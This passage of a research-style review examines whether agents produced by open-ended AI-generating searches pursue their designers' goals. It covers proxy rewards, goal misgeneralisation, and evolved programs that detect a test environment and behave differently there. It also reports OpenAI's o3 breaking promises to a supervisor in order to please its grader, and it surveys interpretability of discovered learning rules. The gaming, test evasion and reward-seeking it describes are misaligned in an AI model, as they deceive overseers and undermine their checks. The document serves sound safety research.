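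The effect of supervision also depends on what it corrects the agents towards. An automatic outer loop pushes them towards the explicit incentive, which would make matters worse if that incentive were only survival and copying. To prevent the outcome Pope has in mind, the supervisor would need some standard for what people want, and Clune's outline doesn't include one.

By Pope's own test, the analogy applies quite well to an AI-GA in which the search produces the agents' rewards and scores the agents only on the results of their whole lifetimes. It gives good reason to expect that such agents will pursue something other than the explicit incentive, though it doesn't show what. If the search also runs long lifetimes and discards what the agents learn, the analogy gives some reason to expect a sudden leap. An AI-GA whose agents learn directly from the outer score, with frequent corrections,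 has much less in common with evolution, so the theoretical arguments about proxies are a better guide to that design than human history is.

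## Experiments on whether agents pursue what the outer search rewarded

Researchers have been running outer searches and examining the goals of the resulting agents since the early 1990s, mostly with very simple learners. Their experiments show three outcomes. An agent may game the score, scoring well without doing what its designer wanted. It may pursue a proxy, something other than the score that tends to raise the score. Or it may pursue reward itself, which requires the agent to have some idea of what scores it.

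Gaming is a kind of behaviour, while the other two outcomes concern what drives behaviour, so they can overlap. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles because that earned more points than finishing the race. The boat gamed its score without having any concept of being scored. Meinke contrasts it with a language model that could cheat on a programming task but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it. That model behaves as intended, but only because it is pursuing reward.

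### The best reward in a small world

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved simulated creatures, each born with a fixed network that scored how good its current situation was. During its lifetime, each creature learned to act in ways that raised this score. Evolution selected the scoring networks only by whether the creatures carrying them lived long enough to pass them on. Survival in such a world depends on many things at once, so it is hard to say how the inherited networks compared with the best possible ones.

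Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, chose worlds small enough to work this out. They separated the fitness measure, which the outer search uses to compare agents, from the reward, which the agent learns from during its life. Let r be a reward function, w a world drawn from some collection, and h(r, w) the whole life of an agent that learns from r in w. If F gives the fitness of a life, the optimal reward is

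r* = arg max_r E[F(h(r, w))]

where the average is over worlds. Nothing in this definition requires r* to resemble F.

The main example is a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls. One corner always has food and another always has water. These corners stay the same throughout a life but change from one life to the next. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

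The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the relevant estimate a little towards

reward just received + 0.99 × best estimate for the next situation

The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations and measured the average fitness that each produced over lives of 75,000 steps. This was the best:

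| Agent's condition | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent gains no fitness whether or not it is thirsty, but the best reward still penalises thirst by an extra 0.04. Singh and colleagues ignored the two conditions without hunger when they calculated this penalty, because those conditions were so infrequent. Many rewards did better than the best one based on fitness alone, which must treat thirsty and non-thirsty agents alike, and all of these better rewards penalised thirst.

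This is probably because the penalty makes the value of water easier to learn. Suppose a hungry and thirsty young agent happens to drink. If its reward tracks only fitness, drinking doesn't change the reward, which increases only after the agent has crossed the grid and eaten. Q-learning then has to pass the credit back from the meal to the drink, one step at a time, over many trips. With the best reward function, the agent's reward rises from −0.05 to −0.01 as soon as it drinks.

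The penalty also has to be small. A drink that lasts ten steps spares a hungry agent a penalty of about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, less than the reward for a single meal. Some of the other rewards favored not being thirsty so strongly that the agents spent too little time eating.

This is a clear case of a useful proxy. The search selected only for fitness, and the agents that did best had a desire to drink, which the fitness measure doesn't include. The desire does no harm in this world, where thirst interferes with eating. If thirst stopped interfering, the same agents would still have a reason to go and drink, though Singh and colleagues did not test them in such a world.

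In their other experiment, the desire looks more like curiosity. The grid contains two boxes, and a closed box always has food in it. An agent that opens one has a single step to eat the food before it escapes. In one version, food appears only in the second half of a life of 20,000 steps, so the agent can't earn any fitness in the first 10,000. The best of more than 54,000 rewards still made opening boxes attractive in itself. Agents with this reward practised from the start and were ready when food appeared, while those with fitness-based rewards still had to learn that boxes were worth opening. Someone who watched only the first half would have seen agents pursuing something that earned no fitness.

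These experiments show that the best reward for a given fitness measure can differ from that measure, but not that a search will usually find such a reward. Singh and colleagues checked every option on a short list, which evolution can't do. They could also read each agent's reward directly as four numbers, whereas a search that stores the learning rule in a network's weights provides no such numbers.

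The proxies' advantage probably also depended on the agents' limits. Q-learning eventually finds the best behaviour for whatever reward it is given, so with unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for fitness should do about as well as one rewarded for proxies. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, likewise treat rewards that differ from the designer's goals as a way to compensate for an agent's limitations. A search might therefore gain less from proxies as its agents become better learners, but nothing would select against a proxy that had merely become unnecessary.

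### Gaming the score

The thirsty agents ate often, as their designers wanted. But outer searches also find ways to score well that their designers didn't want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an evolutionary search that was meant to repair a faulty program for sorting lists. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The search found a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order.

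In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs, similar to those in Tierra, from evolving to copy faster, so that he could study other effects of mutation. Whenever a program mutated, the system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The inputs in the test environment never changed, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The programs next evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance and copied faster afterwards.

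As in Harris's model of deception, the behaviour spread without any motive, because programs that lacked it were deleted. An agent therefore doesn't have to pursue reward, or even learn, for gaming to occur. Anyone building an AI-GA would have to expect gaming from the beginning, long before the agents were intelligent.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied a less obvious form of gaming under controlled conditions. A system that recommends articles can become more accurate by learning what its users like, but also by changing what they like or driving away the users it predicts badly. The "shift" in the title is this effect of an algorithm on its own future inputs. Designers may try to rule it out by training the system only on its immediate results, so that it gains nothing in training from influencing what comes later.

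Krueger and colleagues built simple tests of whether agents pursue what the outer search rewarded. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses between a move that gives more reward now and a move that gives less now but improves the next round. It is trained only on the immediate reward, so it should always choose the first move. The researchers then added an outer loop that compares several learners over a longer period and copies the more successful ones. Learners that happen to choose the second move get more reward over that period, so the outer loop can favour them.

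With meta-learning added, the learners sometimes failed the test by taking advantage of their influence on the future. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners also improved their performance by changing the population of users. Krueger and colleagues remedied this in their tests by repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that improved its surroundings would leave the benefit to another learner.

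This result is unusual because the outer loop brought the learners closer to the explicit incentive. It rewarded long-run performance, and the learners acted as if they cared about long-run performance, even though the designers had relied on the inner training to keep them short-sighted. The tests are small and the failures did not occur every time, but the results show that a restriction on the inner learner can fail when the outer search has a longer horizon. Swapping environments would also be awkward in an AI-GA meant to let a population build up knowledge and culture in one world.

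### Proxies that fail in new surroundings

Around 2022, researchers began testing whether trained agents would keep pursuing a proxy after it stopped leading to the reward, a failure they called goal misgeneralisation. In the best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. In another of their games, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce during training. In levels with many more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

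The keys are like the water in the hungry-thirsty world. An agent needs them to get what the training rewards, so wanting them helps it. Once keys are plentiful, wanting them wastes its time. The agents stayed competent in the new levels, so researchers describe the problem as one of goals rather than ability. But these were ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, and no outer search chose how they learned.

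These experiments showed that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how to predict it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, still found no principled account of how an agent's training history determines what it will do in new environments. To help develop one, they trained agents on more than 100 different task sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

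The usual remedy is to add training situations in which the proxy and the intended goal differ, such as levels with the coin in different places. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may not work on an agent that pursues reward itself. Such an agent collects the coin wherever the designer puts it, if it expects reward for doing so. Training will not correct this reward-seeking as long as the agent predicts its reward accurately.

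### Learning to side with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking in language models. They count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader, the process that scores its answers, and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. The definition applies whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or only as a means to a later goal.

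Asking a model about its motives, or telling it in a prompt what the grader wants, doesn't work well. Some models recognised the test, and one said it should side with users because graders would reward that answer. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing what different parties preferred.

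The method has three steps:

1. Make two copies of a model. Train one on documents in which the grader prefers some feature f and another party, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite. Train the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
2. Give both copies the same tasks and record how often each produces f.
3. Subtract the second copy's rate from the first's. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader.

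The other party is necessary because a model told only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing. For most tests, f was a trivial choice of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

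They then applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose on average as training went on. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the training had not simply made it more responsive to everything it read.

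A more serious test required the model to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and completing a task. One version of the documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other version reversed these preferences. The late copy of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two copies.

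Both versions of the documents lowered the early copy's rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. This affects the rates themselves more than the gap between them, because both versions discuss honesty.

Training a model to game its score also seems to strengthen its motive to seek reward, although the two are different things. The researchers compared an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the one trained to cheat.

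This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks its grader wants, but weaker evidence of how common the effect is. The trend comes from one training run, its strength varied between tasks, and the tests involved programming, where Højmark and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the work on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after similar training, and did not find the trend. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the original result, but it is a reason to doubt Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

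### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

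Suppose a developer divides 100,000 training episodes equally among ten environments. A trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in at most 10,000 episodes. With 10,000 environments, the same trick can earn reward in at most ten. A strategy that works in every environment can earn reward in up to 100,000 episodes in both cases. One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and do it, which is useful wherever there is a grader.

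*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In the model, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if training is diverse enough, even if such reasoning is very rare at the start. The diversity required rises roughly as a power of that initial rarity. This is a hypothesis about real training, which has many features the toy model leaves out.

A trait can also spread without helping to earn any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows a trait through training with the Price equation, which Hendrycks applied to competition among AI systems. In its toy model, every possible answer has a fixed trait score s, so the second term of the equation disappears and each training step changes the average trait by

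Cov(ω, s)

where ω is the factor by which the step multiplies an answer's probability. The trait becomes more common whenever answers with more of it gain probability, whatever the reason for the gain. The simulations kept the rewards the same while varying how the trait was distributed among the answers. Reward then rose identically in each case, but the trait did not. Somebody who watched only the score could not have told these cases apart.

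AI-GAs are meant to generate endlessly varied environments, and variety was the remedy in the coin experiment. An agent trained with coins in thousands of different places is unlikely to learn to run to the right, but the same variety might make it more likely to learn to pursue reward itself. An AI-GA could therefore produce fewer agents that pursue crude proxies and more that pursue reward. The reward-seeking agents would be harder to detect because they would do well in every environment where the scoring worked.

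Strategies other than reward-seeking can also work everywhere. Curiosity is useful in many worlds, and so is trying to do what a task's designer evidently intended. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a schemer, an AI that seeks to be selected only so that it can pursue some long-term goal, also has a single goal that applies in every context. It adds that a schemer needs extra reasoning about when to stop cooperating, which might weaken if training never uses it. So variety in the training worlds favors general strategies as a group, but which one wins also depends on other things, such as how likely each is to arise at the start.

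Language models such as o3 learn from human text before any reinforcement learning, and that text contains a good deal about tests, graders and how to please them. An AI-GA's agents, if they started from nothing, would first have to discover that something was scoring them. Drawing on the internet, as Clune suggests, would make this much easier.

However, meta-learning directly selects for something close to reward-seeking, since it favours agents that quickly find out what earns reward in an unfamiliar world. A network can do this by reacting to the reward signal without representing where the signal comes from, and Højmark and colleagues would not count that as reward-seeking. But an agent intelligent enough to model its situation may fairly easily go from reacting to reward to seeking it.

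It would then matter which score the agent pursued. An agent that pursued the reward inside each world might be indifferent to the outer search. An agent that understood the outer search might instead try to get copied, making the explicit incentive its own goal.

Højmark et al. and van der Weij et al. both studied reinforcement learning in hand-designed pipelines, not AI-GAs, so applying their results to open-ended search is an extrapolation. Researchers could test it by running several searches with the same computing power but different numbers of worlds, then placing the resulting agents in new worlds where they can either do the task or tamper with the mechanism that scores it. If agents from searches with more worlds tampered more often, that would directly support the extrapolation.

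## Can people inspect and verify a learning algorithm that a search discovered?

Most of the experiments on agents' goals judged the agents by their behaviour. Looking inside an agent might reveal problems before they affect its behaviour, but Clune expects whatever an AI-GA produces to be very hard to understand. How right he is may depend on whether people are inspecting the learning rule that the search discovered, an agent that learned with that rule, or the goals that the agent acquired.

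A learning rule determines how experience changes an agent, so what the agent learns also depends on its experience. Somebody can therefore understand the rule completely and still not know the agent's goals. The agents in the hungry-thirsty world all used Q-learning, a rule that fits on one line, and whether they sought water depended on their rewards. Knowing the rewards as well isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues knew how their agent learned and that it earned reward only for collecting the coin, but they had to move the coin to find out that the agent had learned to run to the right.

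The learning rule can also be hard to separate from the agent that uses it. A recurrent network that learns through changes in its activity uses the same weights for learning and acting, so there is no separate rule to examine.

### Rules that people can read

When a search writes its learning rules as code, people can read them. A well-known example is Lion, an optimizer that Chen, Liang and colleagues found with an evolutionary search (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023). An optimizer decides how to change each of a network's weights after every batch of training examples. The search started from AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimizer. It kept a population of 1,000 programs and scored them by using them to train small networks. In each round, it picked two programs at random, copied the better one with a small change, such as an extra statement, and discarded the oldest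 program in the population.

The results were not very readable at first. By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements in a typical program had no effect on its output. Software removed these automatically, but what remained of Lion still included an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. The program overwrote the result of the cosine before using it. Three other statements squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, which is a roundabout way of finding whether the number is positive or negative. The program also updated its memory, v, in two steps. With rounded constants, they are

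a = 0.9v + 0.1g

v ← 1.1a − 0.1g = 0.99v + 0.01g

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the network's error would change if a weight increased slightly. The two steps amount to one running average of past gradients. After these and a few other simplifications, the whole rule for a weight w is

w ← w − η × (sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

where m is the running average, η sets the size of the steps, and λ sets how strongly the rule pulls weights towards zero. Apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, either up or down.

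The published rule is a simplified version of the program that the search found. For example, the program's unrounded constants give about 0.997 instead of 0.99. Chen and colleagues also dropped the arcsine because they saw no loss of quality without it, although it did have some effect. This is an advantage for safety, since people can use the simplified version that they have read instead of the original.

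Reading Lion shows what it does, but not why it works so well. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which helps a network generalise. In one experiment, a network trained with Lion made more errors on its training images than one trained with AdamW, but was about 2 percentage points more accurate on new images. This result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

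The theory behind Lion came after its discovery. According to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), researchers showed in 2024 that Lion minimises the error subject to a limit on the size of each weight, |w| ≤ 1/λ. The formula shows why, once the reason is pointed out. The sign term can push a weight by at most η per step, and beyond the limit the pull towards zero is stronger than that. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that a measure of how far the training is from settling has an upper bound proportional to √d / K^(1/4), for d weights and K steps, so taking 16 times as many steps halves the bound.

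The formula also doesn't show where Lion will be useful. Its advantage over AdamW was smaller with small batches, and on some large language and image-text datasets the two didn't differ significantly. Real training tasks were more than 10,000 times larger than the ones in the search, and Chen and colleagues found that a search could keep improving its scores on small tasks while its programs got worse on larger ones. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, therefore recommends testing discovered optimizers especially carefully across model sizes.

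A developer could use the same Lion formula to train a network for almost any purpose, so inspecting the formula doesn't show what goals the network will have.

### Rules stored in network weights

Many searches store the rule in a neural network instead, and researchers then have to decode it. The most successful attempt to do so is in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*. The search modified PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that penalises large changes in an agent's behaviour at each update, by replacing the penalty with a small network that had a single layer of 128 artificial neurons.

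The network's inputs all came from two quantities. One, r, is the probability that the agent will now take an action divided by the probability before the update. The other, A, measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Because there were only two, the researchers could plot the entire rule as a heat map, and they saw two main differences from PPO. If an action has turned out badly and its probability has already fallen a long way, the learned rule raises that probability again, so the agent keeps trying actions that currently look poor. If an action has turned out well, the rule gradually reduces the incentive to make it more likely, and the most extreme values of A, which may be errors, eventually have no effect.

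They then wrote down a penalty with both features:

(r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2), if A is zero or positive

log(r)A − 0.6 tanh(log(r)A / 0.6), if A is negative

with any negative result replaced by zero. Agents trained with this formula did about as well as agents trained with the network, and both beat PPO on most of the simulated robots in the tests. The researchers left out some sharp spikes in the heat map because including them didn't improve performance. They suspected that the spikes were accidents of the way the network represented the rule, but did not establish this.

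The search was unusually easy to decode because its designers had planned for it. They considered giving the network other inputs, such as information about the task or the progress of training, but decided against it partly because many inputs would have made the analysis harder. Nothing in an AI-GA's search would favor algorithms that are easy to analyze unless its makers rewarded simplicity.

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, took on a less convenient case. Their optimizers were recurrent networks that received only the gradient and had learned to solve one of four small problems, the largest of which was training a network of 82,250 weights to recognise handwritten digits. The state of such an optimizer is a long list of numbers, h, which changes at each step according to some function F(h,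 g). The researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that stay the same as long as the gradient does. Close to a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly, and its activity separates into independent parts that each follow

v ← βv + αg + constant

The learned optimizers used mostly familiar techniques. One was momentum, which means continuing to move in the direction of recent gradients. They also limited their response to very large gradients, and on two of the four problems they followed a built-in schedule that changed the step size over time. Like some hand-designed optimizers, they took smaller steps after large gradients, but they did so through a new mechanism.

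These results are encouraging, because nobody had required the networks to use techniques that people would recognise. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they still lack "a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together. The finding that the digit optimizer treated different layers differently was only a correlation, and the optimizer may have been responding to something else. Inspectors looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour would need to account for everything the network does, not just the mechanisms they recognise.

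DiscoRL, the search for learning rules that Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is closer to what an AI-GA would need. Its rule is a neural network that starts out random and takes an agent's rewards and predictions as input. Some of these predictions have no preassigned meaning, so the search can discover what is worth predicting. (In 2020, the search in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* had already found its own alternative to value functions, the estimates of future reward that most hand-designed rules use.) Oh and colleagues analysed DiscoRL's predictions and found that they identified upcoming events, such as large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's choices would be.

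That helps people understand what the agents track, but they may still not know how the rule uses each prediction. A forecast of a large reward could make an agent repeat what it is doing, explore more, or ignore other signals for a while. The researchers have released the trained rule and its code, so outsiders can investigate this. The rule improved as the researchers added more varied and complex training environments, which gives developers a reason to keep enlarging the search even if the analysis doesn't keep up.

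### The price of a readable rule

If readable rules worked as well as unreadable ones, developers could simply insist on them. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several ways of discovering rules for reinforcement learning and rated them as follows:

| Form of the discovered rule | Readability | Ability to handle complicated rules |
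|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Bad | Best |
| Network copied into another of the same size | Bad | Good |
| Network copied into a smaller one | Bad | Good |
| Network translated into a formula | Medium | Bad |
| Code proposed by a language model | Good | Medium |

The readability ratings are the researchers' own judgement. Translation is difficult because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Two of the rules in the comparison had 19 and 20 inputs and kept a memory of earlier steps. Translating them from a window of 20 steps would have required the software to find a formula in at least 380 variables, so Goldie and colleagues did not try. The formulas that the software does find tend to contain many unexplained constants.

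Language models wrote the most readable rules and explained them in plain English. But they needed a good existing rule to start from, and they failed badly when that rule had many unfamiliar inputs. The experiments used OpenAI's o3-mini, which is far behind the models of 2026, so newer models may do better. A model's explanation of its own code can be wrong, so somebody still has to check it.

Code can also be hard to check. *OPTScientist* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that design optimizers, lists "poor auditability" among the problems with letting a search write arbitrary code. It instead uses a restricted programming language in which every optimizer must declare what it stores and which operations it performs. This seems sensible for optimizers, because people know roughly what parts an optimizer needs. It is harder to apply to an AI-GA, whose purpose is to invent parts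 that nobody has thought of.

### Agents that match a known ideal

Another approach is to compare the agent with something people already understand. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on 14 small tasks for which they could calculate the best possible behaviour. In ten tasks the agent predicted the next observation, such as a coin toss, and in the other four it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with accurate beliefs about how common each kind of coin or machine is, updates them correctly after every observation, and acts to maximise its expected reward. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from this ideal.

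The researchers also compared the networks' internal states with those of the Bayes-optimal agent. They trained a small translator to convert each network state into a Bayes-optimal state, and checked whether the translated state led to the same output. It nearly always did. Translating in the opposite direction worked less well, probably because the networks stored more information than the task required. For example, a Bayes-optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, since only the number of heads and tails matters. A network may be in a different state after each, in which case the Bayes-optimal state has no single correct translation.

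This is much stronger evidence than behaviour alone, but a match between internal states means little unless the outputs match too. On the slot-machine tasks, the internal states of untrained networks also matched well, perhaps because a large random network gives nearly every history its own state, which a translator can then learn to look up.

The comparison requires knowing the ideal, which nobody can calculate for an agent that writes software or runs a business. Mikulik and colleagues think their method could still compare two agents with each other. They think the main difficulty with more complex agents would be finding test inputs that cover enough of the agents' possible experiences.

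Bayes-optimal behaviour is also optimal only for the tasks in training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in new situations as if it knew how uncertain it should be. If all the slot machines in training paid out at least half the time, the agent will treat a run of losses on a much worse machine as bad luck for longer than it should. The researchers changed the training to make agents sensitive to their own lack of knowledge, and this worked at least in simple decision experiments. For an AI-GA, whose agents might be used in the real world after training in simulation, that sensitivity could matter more than optimal behaviour in the simulation.

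### What verification can establish

People can sometimes prove something about a rule without understanding it. A theorem about methods like PPO guarantees that an agent's expected reward never falls from one update to the next, and eventually reaches the maximum, if the penalty is never negative and both the penalty and its slope are zero when the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* uses a network built to satisfy these conditions whatever its weights are, so the guarantee holds for every rule the search could find.

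The theorem assumes exact calculations, and real training only approximates them. More importantly, it guarantees that the agent will get as much reward as possible, which is desirable only if the reward matches what people want. A similar proof about an agent's goals would need a mathematical definition of a harmful goal, and nobody has a satisfactory one.

Without a proof, people have to rely on testing. Suppose that an agent fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

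(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05) ≈ −3

If an agent fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p after n trials without a failure is the value that makes this probability 0.05. For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Thus 10,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the agent fails less than 3 times in 10,000. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

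The real failure rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but no amount of testing of this kind can show that it is zero.

The calculation also assumes that the testers chose the agent before they saw its results. This assumption is easy to violate when a search produces many candidates. If 1,000 agents each fail 6 times in 10,000, twice the limit above, each has only about a 0.25% chance of passing 10,000 trials, but two or three will probably pass by luck. A developer who tested them all and kept the ones with perfect records would be misled about how often they fail. Developers can avoid this by testing the survivors again on fresh trials and keeping those results out of the search. If the search uses the results, the test becomes part of the explicit incentive, and agents may evolve to behave differently during the test, as Charles Ofria's self-copying programs did.

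### Agents that keep learning

The 3/n limit applies only to an agent that stays the same. If an assistant passes 10,000 trials and then learns from its users for a year, the trials are evidence only about how it behaved before that year. Its users might have rewarded it for hiding bad news. Its chance of failure now depends on a history the testers never saw.

Freezing the weights doesn't necessarily stop a meta-learned agent from learning, because it may learn through changes in its activations. Developers would have to reset its memory after every task, which would also remove much of the benefit of an agent that learns.

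Even tiny worlds have an enormous number of possible histories. In the simplest slot-machine task of Mikulik and colleagues, each step has four possible outcomes, because the agent chooses one of two machines and then wins or loses. Over 20 steps, that makes 4^20 histories, or about 1.1 trillion. Running 10,000 trials would cover a negligible fraction of them.

Inspection can make testing much more powerful here. A Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only how often each machine has won and lost, and after 20 steps there are 1,771 possible combinations of those four numbers. If inspectors could show that a network tracks only these counts, testers could check every combination. The trained networks seem to remember somewhat more, so this shortcut wouldn't be completely safe, but it shows why even a partial understanding of an agent can be valuable.

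Testers could instead let many copies of the agent learn for as long as people intend to use it, and count a lifetime as a failure if anything went seriously wrong at any point. After 10,000 lifetimes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3 in 10,000 lifetimes. This limit would be statistically valid, but the test would take a huge amount of computation. At 200 million steps each, the length of DiscoRL's longest lifetimes, 10,000 lifetimes would take 2 trillion steps. The lifetimes would also have to resemble the ones the agents will have in the real world, including encounters with people who try to corrupt them.

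A less demanding compromise is to retest the agent regularly and limit how much it can learn between tests. How well this works would depend on whether the agent's behaviour changes gradually, and people can't assume it does if they don't understand its learning rule.

### Automatic interpretability

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues hoped that researchers would develop ways to understand new architectures automatically, without analysing each one by hand. They admitted that the problem is hard to state precisely enough for a machine to work on, because nobody has agreed on what counts as understanding a network. As a first step, they suggested applying existing methods to agents from current open-ended searches to see where the methods fail.

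Some existing methods should carry over to new designs. The search for fixed points can work on many kinds of systems whose internal state changes over time. The translator that Mikulik and colleagues used needs only an agent's states and outputs, so nobody has to interpret individual neurons. They suggest that it could one day group very different agents that work in the same way, so that a safety finding about one agent would apply to its whole group. This would help greatly with an AI-GA, which might produce thousands of agents.

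But these studies used standard recurrent networks on small problems, and the researchers chose the architecture themselves. Much of the interpretability research since then has focused on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, so it is still uncertain in 2026 how well automatic tools would work on an architecture that a search discovered. Human effort may be less of an obstacle than Ecoffet and colleagues feared, because the AI systems of 2026 can do much of the work that used to require an expert. It may be harder to tell whether an explanation is correct or only sounds convincing.

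A blind test could show whether people can inspect and verify a learning algorithm that a search discovered. Researchers would run a search that invents architectures and learning rules, and deliberately give some of the resulting agents unwanted goals, much as Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular party when they checked their method. Inspectors would get the agents' code and weights, but no information about their training, and would predict what each agent would do after a long period of further learning in unfamiliar worlds. Other people would make the same predictions from behavioural tests alone. If the inspectors did clearly better, and kept doing so as the agents became more capable and their architectures less familiar, there would be much less reason to share Clune's worry about opacity. If they did no better, people would have to judge an AI-GA's agents by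 their behaviour, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect them to do with complex AI in general.

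## Can a selection environment be designed to produce cooperative or ethical agents?

If people can't reliably read an agent's goals, they could try to arrange the search so that agents with good goals do best. Clune worried that violent, competitive worlds would breed violent agents, and by the same reasoning a different world might breed kinder ones. The designer can control at least five things: which agents meet, which agents the search copies, what it punishes, whether agents share rewards, and whether people or the rules of the world determine which agents reproduce.

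Most of the evidence concerns cooperation, which biologists have studied for decades. Helping others puts an agent at a disadvantage relative to selfish agents, so a search that copies the most successful agents will tend to discard helpful ones unless something in the environment offsets that disadvantage.

### A donation game

In the donation game, each of two players can give up c points so that the other gains b points. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives the example of two people who could each donate a blood factor that the other lacks. Suppose c is 1 and b is 3. If both players help, they end up with 2 points each, and if both refuse, they get nothing. But whatever the other player does, an agent ends up with one more point by refusing than by helping.

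Suppose that half the agents in a population are helpers and the search copies agents according to their points. If agents meet at random, each one receives help half the time and gains an average of 1.5 points from it. Refusers keep all 1.5 points, while helpers lose 1 point by helping and are left with 0.5. The helpers gradually disappear, although a population of helpers would be much better off than a population of refusers.

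The designer could instead make a fraction r of the agents meet their own type and let the rest meet at random. If r is 0.2, helpers meet other helpers 60% of the time and refusers meet helpers 40% of the time, so helpers average 0.8 points and refusers 1.2. If r is 0.5, those chances become 75% and 25%, and helpers win by 1.25 to 0.75. Helpers always receive help more often than refusers by exactly r, so helping spreads if

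rb > c

With these numbers, r must be greater than 1/3. The condition is the same whatever share of the population already helps.

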